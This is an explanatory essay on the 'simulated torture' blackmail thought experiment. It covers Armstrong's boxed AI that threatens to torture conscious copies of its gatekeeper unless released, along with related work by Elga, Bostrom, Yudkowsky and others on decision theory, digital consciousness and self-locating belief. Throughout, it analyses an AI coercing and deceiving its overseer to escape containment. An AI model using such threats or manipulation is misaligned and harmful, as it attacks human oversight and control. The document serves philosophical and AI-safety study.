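# Blackmail by simulated torture: can a threat against copies of a person bind the person?

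## The threat and the ideas needed to follow it

Blackmail by simulated torture is a thought experiment in which an agent, usually an artificial intelligence confined to a computer, threatens to create conscious copies of a person and torture them unless the person meets its demand. The agent then suggests that the person may already be one of the copies. The case belongs to decision theory, which studies what it is rational to choose, and to the theory of self-locating belief, which concerns what people should believe about who, where or when they are.

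The best-known version comes from the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who published it in 2010. A man named Dave is talking to an AI in a "box", meaning that it runs on an isolated machine and can communicate only through a crude text terminal. Dave can release it. He has spoken to it once before, for three seconds, about the weather. This time it has had twenty seconds to persuade him and has failed. As he is about to leave, the AI writes that if he does not let it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years (years as the copy experiences them, however little time the computer takes).

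While Dave is thinking about this, the AI adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and give it all the experiences he has had since. So each copy will sit at a terminal, read the same threat and decide whether to release the AI, which will torture only those who refuse. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

The added detail changes the threat into a different one. With the opening sentence alone, Dave knows that he is a man at a terminal and that other people will suffer if he refuses. How far that moves him depends on how much he cares about them and on what he thinks a freed AI would do to everybody else. If he cared nothing for his copies, he could walk out of the room. With the added detail, even a man who cares only about himself has a reason to worry, because each copy is tortured if that copy refuses, and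 every copy has Dave's memories and sees what Dave sees on the screen. If Dave is one of the copies, he will be tortured for walking out.

A *hostage threat* is a threat to harm copies, made to someone who is sure of not being one of them. A *self-locating threat* works by making its target unsure whether he or she is the original or a copy. The *original* is the person outside the simulation, whose choice can actually release the AI. A *copy* is a conscious duplicate, simulated or physical, whose memories and experiences seem from the inside just like the original's. Under the self-locating threat, what Dave's choice brings about depends on which of these he is:

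| Who is choosing | If he releases the AI | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The original | The AI goes free | The AI stays in the box, and nobody tortures him |
| A copy | Nothing changes outside the simulation, and he escapes torture | Nothing changes outside the simulation, and the AI tortures him for a thousand subjective years |

A copy who presses the release button frees nobody, because his button is part of the simulation. His surrender helps the AI only because the original is thinking the same thoughts and may surrender for the same reason.

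### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than Armstrong's story. Adam Elga (2002), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a philosophy preprint that reached print in 2004, imagined a villain who learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Rolf Nelson, a blogger, had humans do the threatening: they would deter a rogue AI by making it suspect that it was running in a simulation. When he came across Elga's paper, he remarked in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that it took a similar approach, "but with humans rather than AI's". Armstrong's version, with the AI as blackmailer, followed in 2010. Scott Alexander retold it on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), and gave it the name "simulation capture". (Roko's basilisk, a notorious relative, does without any message from the blackmailer.)

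One important difference between these versions is when the copies are made. Armstrong's AI says that it *will* create copies if Dave refuses. Read strictly, this means that no copy exists until the original has refused, and that a copy who reads the threat is in a replay of a conversation that is already over. Anyone who was sure that the original would give in could therefore also be sure of not being a copy. This reasoning fails in Alexander's version, because his AI claims to have made its million copies five minutes ago, so they would be running alongside the original whatever he decides.

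Armstrong also asked his readers to suppose that Dave knows, from the AI's design, that it is trustworthy. Otherwise Dave could easily dismiss the threat, because a confined AI would say anything to get out and text alone cannot show that a machine contains millions of people. The assumption rules out bluffing, so the reader has to deal with the reasoning.

Elga similarly stipulates that the villain's enemies never send false or misleading messages, and he is more careful about it. In their letter, they apologize for not addressing the reader by name and refer to "Dr. Evil" and "the duplicate" in the third person throughout, so the letter is true whichever of them reads it. Armstrong's AI calls every listener Dave and tells them all, including the copies, that the copies have yet to be made. An honest AI could not quite say that to a copy. The problem is easy to fix, and Alexander's wording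 more or less fixes it, but it shows that honesty limits what this kind of blackmailer can say.

### Whether a computation can be conscious

The AI has only a computer to work with, so its copies of Dave are running programs. The threat should trouble him only if he thinks such a program could be conscious, able to feel pain and wonder who it is.

The usual reason for thinking so is the *substrate-independence thesis*, which holds that conscious experience can arise in many physical materials, such as silicon or neurons, if they carry out the right kind of computation. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tentatively accept this thesis and tentatively add that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. The main theory behind the thesis is computational functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined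 by its role in a system's processing, whatever the system is made of.

Other theories of consciousness deny this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a particular physical causal structure. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) notes that, according to the theory, ordinary computers lack that structure. On this view, the AI could reproduce everything Dave would say and do without creating anyone who feels anything.

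A more general objection, which goes back to the philosopher John Searle, is that simulating a process is different from having it. A simulated storm is not a storm, however detailed, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that a simulated mind is likewise not a mind. The paper also argues that computation is a description an observer applies to a physical system, and that physics alone does not settle which computation, if any, the system performs. If so, whether the AI's circuits are "running Dave" depends on how somebody chooses to interpret them, and it is hard to see how anyone's agony could depend on that.

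*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) concedes that a static description of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a film of one or a lookup table that someone interprets as a mind. But it argues that a physical machine may have the organization that consciousness requires in its own causal workings. Whether it does depends on what its parts would do if someone intervened on them, which is not up to any observer. A machine with this organization could be conscious even if its makers called it a simulation.

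The reply weakens the claim that simulations are never conscious more than it helps Armstrong's AI. It supplies a test but leaves open whether a brain emulation on ordinary hardware would pass. Armstrong's copies are at least not films, since each has to make a decision. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets out criteria of the same general kind and concludes that they do not settle whether consciousness needs biology.

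Opinion is divided on whether a simulation could have experiences. The experts who answered the survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences, the highest figure for any kind of system listed. The survey did not define the kinds, so respondents may have had different machines in mind. Philosophers of mind seem less convinced of the underlying theory, functionalism about consciousness. In the 2020 poll that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 36.21% of them accepted or leaned toward it, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*. That made it the most popular view, though well short of a majority.

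Suppose the deniers are right and no computation is ever conscious. The hostage threat then fails, because the AI's programs suffer nothing. The self-locating threat fails too, since Dave can reason that he is conscious, that no simulation is, and that he must therefore be the original. (A simulated Dave would go through the motions of the same argument, but there would be nobody there to be wrong.)

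Two parts of the problem remain even if computers can't be conscious. Elga's duplicate is a living man in a replica of the villain's battlestation, so doubts about computers don't help a victim whose enemies can make such a duplicate. The AI could also run an unconscious model of Dave to predict whether he will give in, and on some theories of rational choice this matters a good deal.

Dave is unlikely to be certain whether machines can be conscious. His doubt lowers the probability that any copies exist, but not to zero, and a low probability may still be enough to worry him when the threat is a thousand years of torture for millions of copies.

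### Credence, expected value and Newcomb's problem

*Credence* is degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). It usually concerns what the world is like, such as whether it will rain or who won the 1955 World Series. But Dave could know exactly what the AI has done, including how many copies it is running and on what hardware, and still not know which of all those people he is. A belief about that is a *self-locating belief*.

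The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will follow. One chance in ten of losing $500, for example, counts as a loss of $50. The theories of rational choice that matter here all recommend the act with the highest expected value, but they disagree about how to work out what would follow from an act. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

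In Newcomb's problem, as stated in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take both boxes or only box B.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If *r* is her credence that the box is full, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × *r*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *r* is, so under CDT she should take both.

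An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything the act indicates, including about others who decide alike. If she takes only box B, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is probably empty. She then has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. Under EDT, she should therefore take only box B.

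Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. To predict well, the predictor needs an accurate model of how she decides, so her procedure has in effect run twice, once in the predictor's model and once in front of the boxes. An FDT agent considers what would happen if this procedure produced "take only box B". The predictor would most likely have foreseen that answer and filled the box, so her calculation gives the same result as EDT's.

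Her reasons are different, and Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, because both depend on the same sum. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one a different color would not have changed the other. EDT gives weight to any correlation between an act and an outcome, while FDT gives weight only to what depends on the output of the procedure.

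Defenders of CDT know that their agents tend to leave with $1,000 while others leave with a million. They usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice, however the agent arrives at it, and that anyone is free to make that choice. They also concede a serious gap in their own theory. Applying it requires working out what would follow if a fixed mathematical function gave a different output from the one it gives, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 31.19% of respondents accepted or leaned toward taking one box.

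*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is closely related to FDT. An agent following UDT chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make, and keeps to that policy whatever it then observes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent also chooses among policies.

The difference appears when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees both full can take the extra $1,000 in box A with no apparent loss, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. FDT and UDT recommend leaving it, because agents whose policy is to take it rarely find box B full.

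Dave's copies are in much the same position as the predictor's model. Each reasons as he does and, if the copies are perfect, reaches the same conclusion. If Dave follows CDT, he takes the others' choices as given and asks what his own act will cause, first if he is the original and then if he is a copy. If he follows EDT, he treats his own refusal as evidence that millions of others refuse too. If he follows FDT or UDT, he asks what happens when everyone who reasons as he does refuses, and he must include any model of him that the AI ran before deciding whether to make the threat.

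## Copies as hostages: whether their suffering is a reason to yield

Suppose Dave is certain that he is the original, because the AI sent only its opening message or because he has proof that he is outside the box. The copies are then hostages, and whether he has any reason to give in depends on how much their suffering should matter to him.

Let *N* be the number of copies, *q* his credence that they will exist if he refuses, *T* the loss from one copy's torture and *C* the loss from releasing the AI. On the simplest reckoning, he should yield if *q* × *N* × *T* is greater than *C*. (This takes for granted that the AI keeps its word, and it ignores the possibility that a known habit of refusing would have kept the AI from threatening him at all.)

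### Reasons to care about a copy

A conscious copy's pain seems to matter for the same reason anyone's pain matters. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, contrasts kicking over a little pyramid of pebbles, which might wrong the person who stacked them but not the pebbles, with kicking a dog, which wrongs the dog even if its owner gave permission. If Dave's copies are conscious, they can be wronged as the dog can, and they also have all of Dave's hopes and fears.

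Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If so, a copy that an AI made an hour ago as a bargaining chip would have as strong a claim not to suffer as Dave does. They also hold that speeding up a computation doesn't change the amount of experience, so the thousand subjective years would count in full.

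Dave may doubt that the copies are conscious. Bostrom describes two pest exterminators who are about to fumigate a sealed building when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether he is sure it wasn't the wind and, on hearing that he isn't, tells him to start. This is obviously reckless, but Bostrom concludes only that uncertainty about digital minds may call for some precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones. Letting a hostile AI out of its box is not that kind of precaution, so Dave still has to weigh the copies' possible suffering against the danger of releasing it.

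If Dave cares about everyone equally, the AI could just as well threaten to simulate and torture strangers. It matters that the victims are copies of him only if he has a special reason to care about people who share his memories.

Special reasons are not odd in themselves. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a parent has at least two reasons not to harm her own child: the child's moral status and her relationship to the child. She can still recognize that other people's children have the same moral status. The question is whether Dave's relationship to a copy matters in a similar way. The best-known argument that it does is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

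Parfit imagined that surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories and character. He cannot be identical to both, and there is no good reason to say that he is one rather than the other. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that the man had survived, and it would be strange if the survival of the other half meant that he died. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity. This continuity is the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that ordinarily connects a person to his own future. Parfit thought that it matters just as much when it has an unusual cause, such as a replicating machine.

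If Parfit is right, it matters when the AI makes the copies. Perfect copies made after Dave refuses, as in Armstrong's opening message, will remember sitting at the terminal and saying no. Psychologically, they continue the Dave who is now deciding about as well as the Dave who drives home does, so he should think of their torture much as he thinks of torture in his own future. The copies in Alexander's version are already running. They continue the Dave who sat down at the terminal, but not the Dave now reading the screen. They are more like twins with whom he shared a very long childhood, and Parfit's argument gives him a weaker reason to care about them.

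Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* uses a simpler test, under which a person should treat two of their own brains alike if they couldn't tell them apart "from the inside", without looking in a mirror or asking a bystander. The author finds the principle innocuous but has trouble accepting some of its implications.

Many people will reject all of this because they think a copy's pain is never *mine*. Philosophers called animalists hold that a person is a living organism, and no program inside a computer continues the life of the organism at the terminal. On this view, after Dave refuses, he should expect to feel the steering wheel and perhaps some guilt, but never what happens inside the machine.

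Parfit would say that this describes the man in the car but begs the question about the man who is still deciding. I doubt that more thought experiments can settle the dispute, but the hostage threat doesn't depend on settling it. If the animalist is right, Dave loses his special reason to care about the copies but keeps the general reason anyone has to prevent a stranger's torture if they can. The objection removes every reason to yield only for someone who cares about nobody but himself.

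### Whether a million identical runs contain a million times the suffering

The AI wants Dave to multiply *T* by *N*, which assumes that each copy's suffering counts separately. But the copies are supposed to be perfect. If the AI runs the same program a million times from the same starting point on reliable machines, every run will pass through exactly the same states. Those runs might amount to a million experiences of torture, or to one experience produced in a million places.

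Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls these views Duplication and Unification. They concern how many experiences there are, which he separates from how many persons there are. He defends Duplication, and his first argument uses a case close to Dave's. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no suffering-based objection to making the copy. Bostrom also finds it farfetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

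The argument gets stronger if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, with probability one, whatever we do. If Unification were true, every possible pain would already exist and nobody could add one. Bostrom concludes that we should accept Duplication, since we can surely affect what experiences there are.

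In 2008 a mailing-list contributor who signed himself Bruno called this "wishful thinking", and he has a point. If a view would make nonsense of ethics, that is a reason to hope it is false, but it doesn't show that the view is false. He thought ethics could survive in a world where every experience occurs, because some histories would still be rare and others common. But if running more copies makes a history more common, and if that matters morally, then the number of runs still matters.

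Bostrom also has non-ethical arguments against Unification, including one about evidence. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some people measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K when the true value is 2.7 K. We can trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. Under Unification there is exactly one of each distinguishable experience, so readings of 3.1 K are as common as readings of 2.7 K, and our reading is no evidence of the true temperature.

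Another of his arguments is that Unification makes experience depend on the wrong things. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that occurs nowhere else in space or time. It might then stop at 10:34, when it began to repeat what some brain in a distant galaxy had already done. Whether a needle in your finger added any pain to the world would depend on events that have no causal connection with you. I find this the most persuasive of his arguments because it requires no view about what ethics must be like.

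The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. Surgeons swap one small part for its counterpart, then another, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of those brains, you would end up on the other side of the table, though there was no moment when you crossed it. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about where *you* are, but at every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience.

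Even under Duplication, adding hardware does not necessarily increase *N*. Bostrom imagines a computer running a mind, then splits each wire lengthwise and insulates the halves from each other until there are two computers. Drawing an imaginary line down a wire changes nothing, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated. The second mind must therefore appear when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs without the other. A blackmailer who thickened the computer's wires, or doubled each logic gate but left the rest of the circuit connected, would not have made a second victim. Bostrom also argues that intermediate cases can contain a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. Bostrom and Shulman's claim that two runs contain "twice as much" experience as one applies only if the runs are independent.

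The two views give Dave very different totals for as long as the copies stay in step:

| What the AI runs | Suffering added under Duplication | Suffering added under Unification |
|---|---|---|
| *N* independent runs that stay identical | *N* × *T* | *T* |
| *N* runs that have come to feel different | *N* × *T* | *N* × *T* |
| Either of these, in an infinite universe that already contains every possible experience | *N* × *T* | Nothing |

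Leaving infinite universes aside, the AI can easily get from the first row to the second by making one cell slightly colder than the next, or by having the torturer hum a different tune to each copy. The copies then have different experiences, so a believer in Unification has to count them all. Unification therefore gives Dave little comfort unless he knows that the AI will fail to do this. It is also rather hard to believe that a change of tune could make what happens a million times worse. Someone who thinks that identical runs add nothing may want to say that nearly identical runs add very little, but this is a new view and needs its own argument.

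Divergence also weakens the special concern that Parfit's argument supports, because psychological connections come in degrees and fade with time. A copy that has been tortured for six hundred years may have hardly any of Dave's memories, plans or character left. By then Dave would have little more reason to care about the copy than about a stranger being tortured, though that is still a strong reason.

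### Mind crime, and why caring makes one easier to extort

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term *mind crime* for cases in which an AI mistreats computations inside it that matter morally. An AI might do this without intending blackmail, for example by simulating people to learn about human psychology and then destroying them when it had learned enough. The book also considers other motives, and *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the passage, lists two: blackmail and "creating indexical uncertainty in outside creatures", which means making someone outside the machine unsure who he is. These correspond to the hostage threat and the self-locating threat, respectively.

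The box does not prevent mind crime, because it protects only the people outside it and the victims are inside with the AI. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that regulators may need to watch for harm that occurs entirely within an AI's private thought.

A blackmailer who threatens to torture simulated people needs a target who knows about the threat and cares about the victims, whereas an AI that tortured them in the course of research would not need anyone to know. In the discussion that followed Armstrong's story, Wei Dai argued that this is a general problem for a friendly AI, meaning one that cares about what is good for people. An unfriendly AI could extort it by threatening to torture simulations of beings it cares about. The same threat would not work on a *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, because it would not care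 whether the simulations suffered.

One could threaten the paperclip maximizer with the loss of paperclips, since it has no other goal and would give something up to save even one. But the threatener would have to reach the maximizer's own stock to do real damage, because making new paperclips and then melting them leaves the maximizer no worse off than before. A torturer, by contrast, can create new victims on its own computers. Wei Dai compared the situation to a negotiation in which one side holds a hundred hostages and the other side holds one.

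Other participants doubted that the comparison made sense. It requires a baseline, presumably what would happen if each side left the other alone, and it is not clear why agents should bargain from that baseline. It also requires a common scale for comparing a friendly AI's losses with a paperclip maximizer's, and there may not be one.

Whether the maximizer can be extorted also depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants paperclips to exist for as long as possible, then making and melting them benefits it slightly. If it regards a bent paperclip as worse than no paperclip, then others can threaten it with bent paperclips, much as Armstrong's AI threatens Dave. So I think Wei Dai's asymmetry is real, but kindness is only one source of it. An agent is easy to extort when it considers something worse than nothing and other agents can produce that thing in quantity with little effort. An AI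 built solely to minimize suffering would be the most vulnerable, since any rival with a large computer could create more suffering.

Threateners can exploit a selfish man's dread of pain, but they have to capture him first. They can threaten an altruist without capturing him, by threatening to hurt others, including copies of him. Whether a wise altruist would give in is a separate question, because an agent known never to give in may receive fewer threats.

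### Raising the number: Pascal's mugging

Impartial concern also extends to everyone outside the box. Suppose *N* is three million, so that the copies would suffer for a total of three billion years. Suppose also, for illustration, that a freed AI would kall all eight billion people on Earth, who have an average of forty years left. Releasing it would then mean the loss of 320 billion years of life. Even if Dave accepts Duplication and is certain that the copies will exist, yielding is better only if a year of torture is worse than losing about 107 years of ordinary life. If his credence is one in a hundred, a year of torture has to be worse than losing more than 10,000 years. He should probably also add something to *C* for the further torture that a freed AI might inflict.

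Some people would still yield at the first of these figures, and fewer would at the second. But the AI can easily strengthen its threat by naming a bigger number. Unless something else in the calculation changes, some *N* will always be large enough to outweigh *C*, however small *q* is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if one weighs five dollars against that many deaths, one would have to be unimaginably confident that he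 is lying to justify refusing to pay.

Yudkowsky worried about how an ideal reasoner would arrive at that confidence. On one influential account, a hypothesis's starting probability should depend on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, halving with each additional bit. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3. So as the stranger adds arrows, the number of victims grows far faster than the probability shrinks, and an AI that reasoned this way and cared about people could end up obeying whoever made the most extreme threat.

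Bostrom's version, published in *Analysis* in 2009, replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to come back the next day with more than it contains. Pascal thinks this very unlikely and gives his odds. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers enough happy life to make the deal worthwhile at those odds. Pascal, who places no limit on the value of happy life, hands over the wallet. If Pascal made a mistake, it was to let the mugger choose the stakes after he had fixed his own credence. Dave would make the same mistake if he settled on *q* and then let the AI choose *N*.

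One answer is that there is a ceiling, *B*, on how bad any amount of suffering can be. The expected loss from refusing is then at most *q* × *B*, and Dave can ignore the threat whenever this is less than *C*, whatever number the AI names. But near the ceiling, additional victims count for almost nothing, even though the last million copies feel as much pain as the first million. Someone with impartial concern will want to know why the later copies' pain should matter less because others are suffering too. A higher ceiling reduces this problem, but it also raises *q* × *B*, which makes it easier for the AI's threat to outweigh *C*.

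Unification, which counts identical experiences only once, limits the total suffering a mugger can threaten. If a human brain can have only a finite number of distinguishable experiences in a thousand years, then there is a largest possible total of suffering of that length. But that total is so vast that a mugger could threaten an enormous amount of suffering without reaching it.

The other main answer is that *q* should fall as the stated number, *N*, rises. It has to fall at least as fast as 1/*N* to stop *q* × *N* from growing. With a boxed AI, we can expect a steep fall at some point, because its computer can run only so many minds and any claim to run more is false. Yudkowsky's stranger avoids this limit by claiming powers from outside the physics we know.

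The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more general reason. If one person can decide the fate of *N* others, only about one in *N* people can be in that position, so anyone should think it correspondingly unlikely that he is. The probability then falls as fast as *N* grows, as it needs to. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that this reasoning also prevents people from learning from evidence. Someone whose credence starts at one in 3↑↑↑↑3 should still not believe the stranger after watching him perform miracles, because no evidence that a human being could take in is strong enough to overcome such odds.

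If the *N* others are copies of the person under threat, Hanson's reasoning implies that someone who knows he is the original can treat a larger number as a reason for disbelief. Suppose Dave begins with a credence of one half that a million copies exist, all seeing what he sees, and thinks that if they do, he is equally likely to be any of the 1,000,001. He then gets proof that he is the original. He was certain to get it if there are no copies, but had only one chance in 1,000,001 if there are. His credence in the copies therefore drops to about one in a million, and *q* × *N* comes to about one copy's torture. It would come to the same if the AI had claimed a billion copies. Not every theory of self-locating belief allows this inference. Without the proof, the same reasoning implies that if the copies exist, Dave is almost certainly one of them.

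## How likely it is that one is a copy

Dave is almost certainly a copy only if he should think himself equally likely to be any of the people who see what he sees. Elga's paper on Dr. Evil gives the best-known argument that he should. Dr. Evil's case is simpler than Dave's because the duplicate is flesh and blood and Dr. Evil knows that it exists.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a replica of the battlestation in its skepticism lab and put a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, inside. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the letter too. If Dup goes through the steps of deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it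 will torture him.

Elga considers two ways Dr. Evil might reason. Before the letter came, he might have thought that nobody can reach him, that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates, and that he should stay certain of being Dr. Evil whatever his enemies create. He would accept that a duplicate would be just as certain, and wrong. After reading the letter, he might reason instead that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in his exact state of mind, so he can't tell which of them he is. He might then conclude that his plans are not worth the risk, since the Force will torture him if he is Dup and holds out.

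Elga sides with the more fearful reasoning. He also claims that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident of being Dup as of being Dr. Evil. Most of the later dispute is about this claim.

### The indifference principle

A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A *centered world* is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, so it specifies a person's whole situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* compares not knowing one's place in the world to having an accurate map but not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. Dr. Evil knows that there is one man on the moon and another in a lab, but he doesn't know which of them he is.

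Elga calls two centered worlds *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals are, at the marked times, in states that feel exactly alike, including their apparent memories. His *indifference principle* is that one should give similar centered worlds equal credence.

Elga's principle requires that the predicaments belong to the same possible world, which keeps it from leading to general skepticism. If all predicaments that feel alike deserved equal credence, you should think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat with experiences just like yours as that you are reading this in the ordinary way. Elga calls this absurd, and his principle doesn't imply it. The world in which you live an ordinary life is different from one that contains only a deluded brain, and you may think the second wildly improbable. The principle applies once you believe that the actual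 world contains both you and somebody who feels just as you do.

The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all getting their experiences from a program labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains feel exactly as he does, he has a reason the rest of us lack to wonder whether he is one of them. If a great many do, he should be confident that he is.

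### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga begins with uncertainty about time. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows that he will wake up briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00. By 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier awakening, so the two will feel the same. When he wakes at 1:00, he should not be sure what time it is. Remembering no earlier awakening does not help him work it out, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

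The main argument is about a man named Al. In the case called DUPLICATION, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, as he knew they would, and he and the duplicate wake up in states that feel exactly alike. TOSS AND DUPLICATION is the same except that during the night the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however the coin lands, so the toss should make no difference to Al's opinion about who he is. The toss supplies a known probability for the proof.

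Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes up in TOSS AND DUPLICATION:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he knew the coin's chance and has learned nothing about how it landed.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the duplication goes the same way after heads as after tails.
3. On the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

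Equal credence follows by algebra. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", HD for "heads, and I am the duplicate", and TA and TD for the same with tails. Claims 2 and 3 then become

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = 0.1 and P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 0.1.

The fractions are equal and have the same numerator, so P(TA) = P(TD). By claim 1, these add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. Putting 0.45 into the left-hand equation gives P(HA) = 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD.

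| | He is Al | He is the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another case, COMA. The researchers toss the coin and make the duplicate as before, but let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This is the supposition in claim 3, so his credence in heads should match the figure there. Elga argues that it should be 10%, because someone was going to wake up feeling this way however the coin landed.

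For anyone who doubts that the two cases match, he adds a version in which both men wake up and the researchers put one into a coma five minutes later. The man who stays awake then learns that the supposition in claim 3 is true. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds should not change what that man thinks about the coin, and neither should removing it, which gives COMA.

Elga rejects the objection that the man who wakes up in COMA should trust his memories of being Al as a child, and so conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. In his reply, Elga describes Al having trouble getting to sleep the night before, because Al knows that he will probably end up in a coma. If the objection were right, whoever woke up should announce with relief, "I made it!" Al would then know in advance that whoever woke up ought to be confident that an improbable toss had come up heads, which Elga finds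 plainly wrong.

In general, he thinks people should trust their memories until they have a reason not to. The man who wakes up has a reason, since he knows that someone would wake up with these memories in either case. But he needn't doubt everything he remembers. If you had received a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear, you could be sure that somebody once held the bear and that it wasn't you. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil while doubting that it happened to *him*. Without this distinction, he would also have to doubt his reasons for doubting, because he relies on memory for what he knows about duplication and the Force's honesty.

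### More than one copy

The argument extends to any number of copies. Elga picks any two similar centered worlds, supposes that the person is in one or the other, and runs the coin argument on that supposition. Every pair comes out equal. If there are *N* copies and one original, each of these *N* + 1 people gets a credence of 1/(*N* + 1), and the credence *p* of being a copy is

*p* = *N* / (*N* + 1).

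With one copy this is one half, with nine copies it is 90%, and with a million it is about 99.9999%. (These figures are for someone who is sure that the copies exist. They also mean that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by stocking his battlestation with duplicates of his own, which made Elga uncomfortable.)

The principle needs technical repairs. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) imagines a scientist in O'Leary's position who doesn't know the half-life of an element she has discovered. There are infinitely many possible values, and she gives each a credence of zero. Since a centered world specifies everything, including the half-life, she also gives every centered world a credence of zero. She therefore satisfies the principle even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening. Dr. Evil could likewise satisfy it while certain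 that he is not a copy, just by hearing about such an element. Weatherson recommends stronger versions of the principle, one of which requires a person to give two similar predicaments equal credence, on the supposition that they are in one of the two.

Weatherson also imagines a thousand duplicates in cells whose colors run gradually around the color wheel, so that nobody can tell neighboring cells apart. If neighboring cells always deserve equal credence, a woman who can see that her walls are green should think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in a green one. He suggests counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments, which solves the problem.

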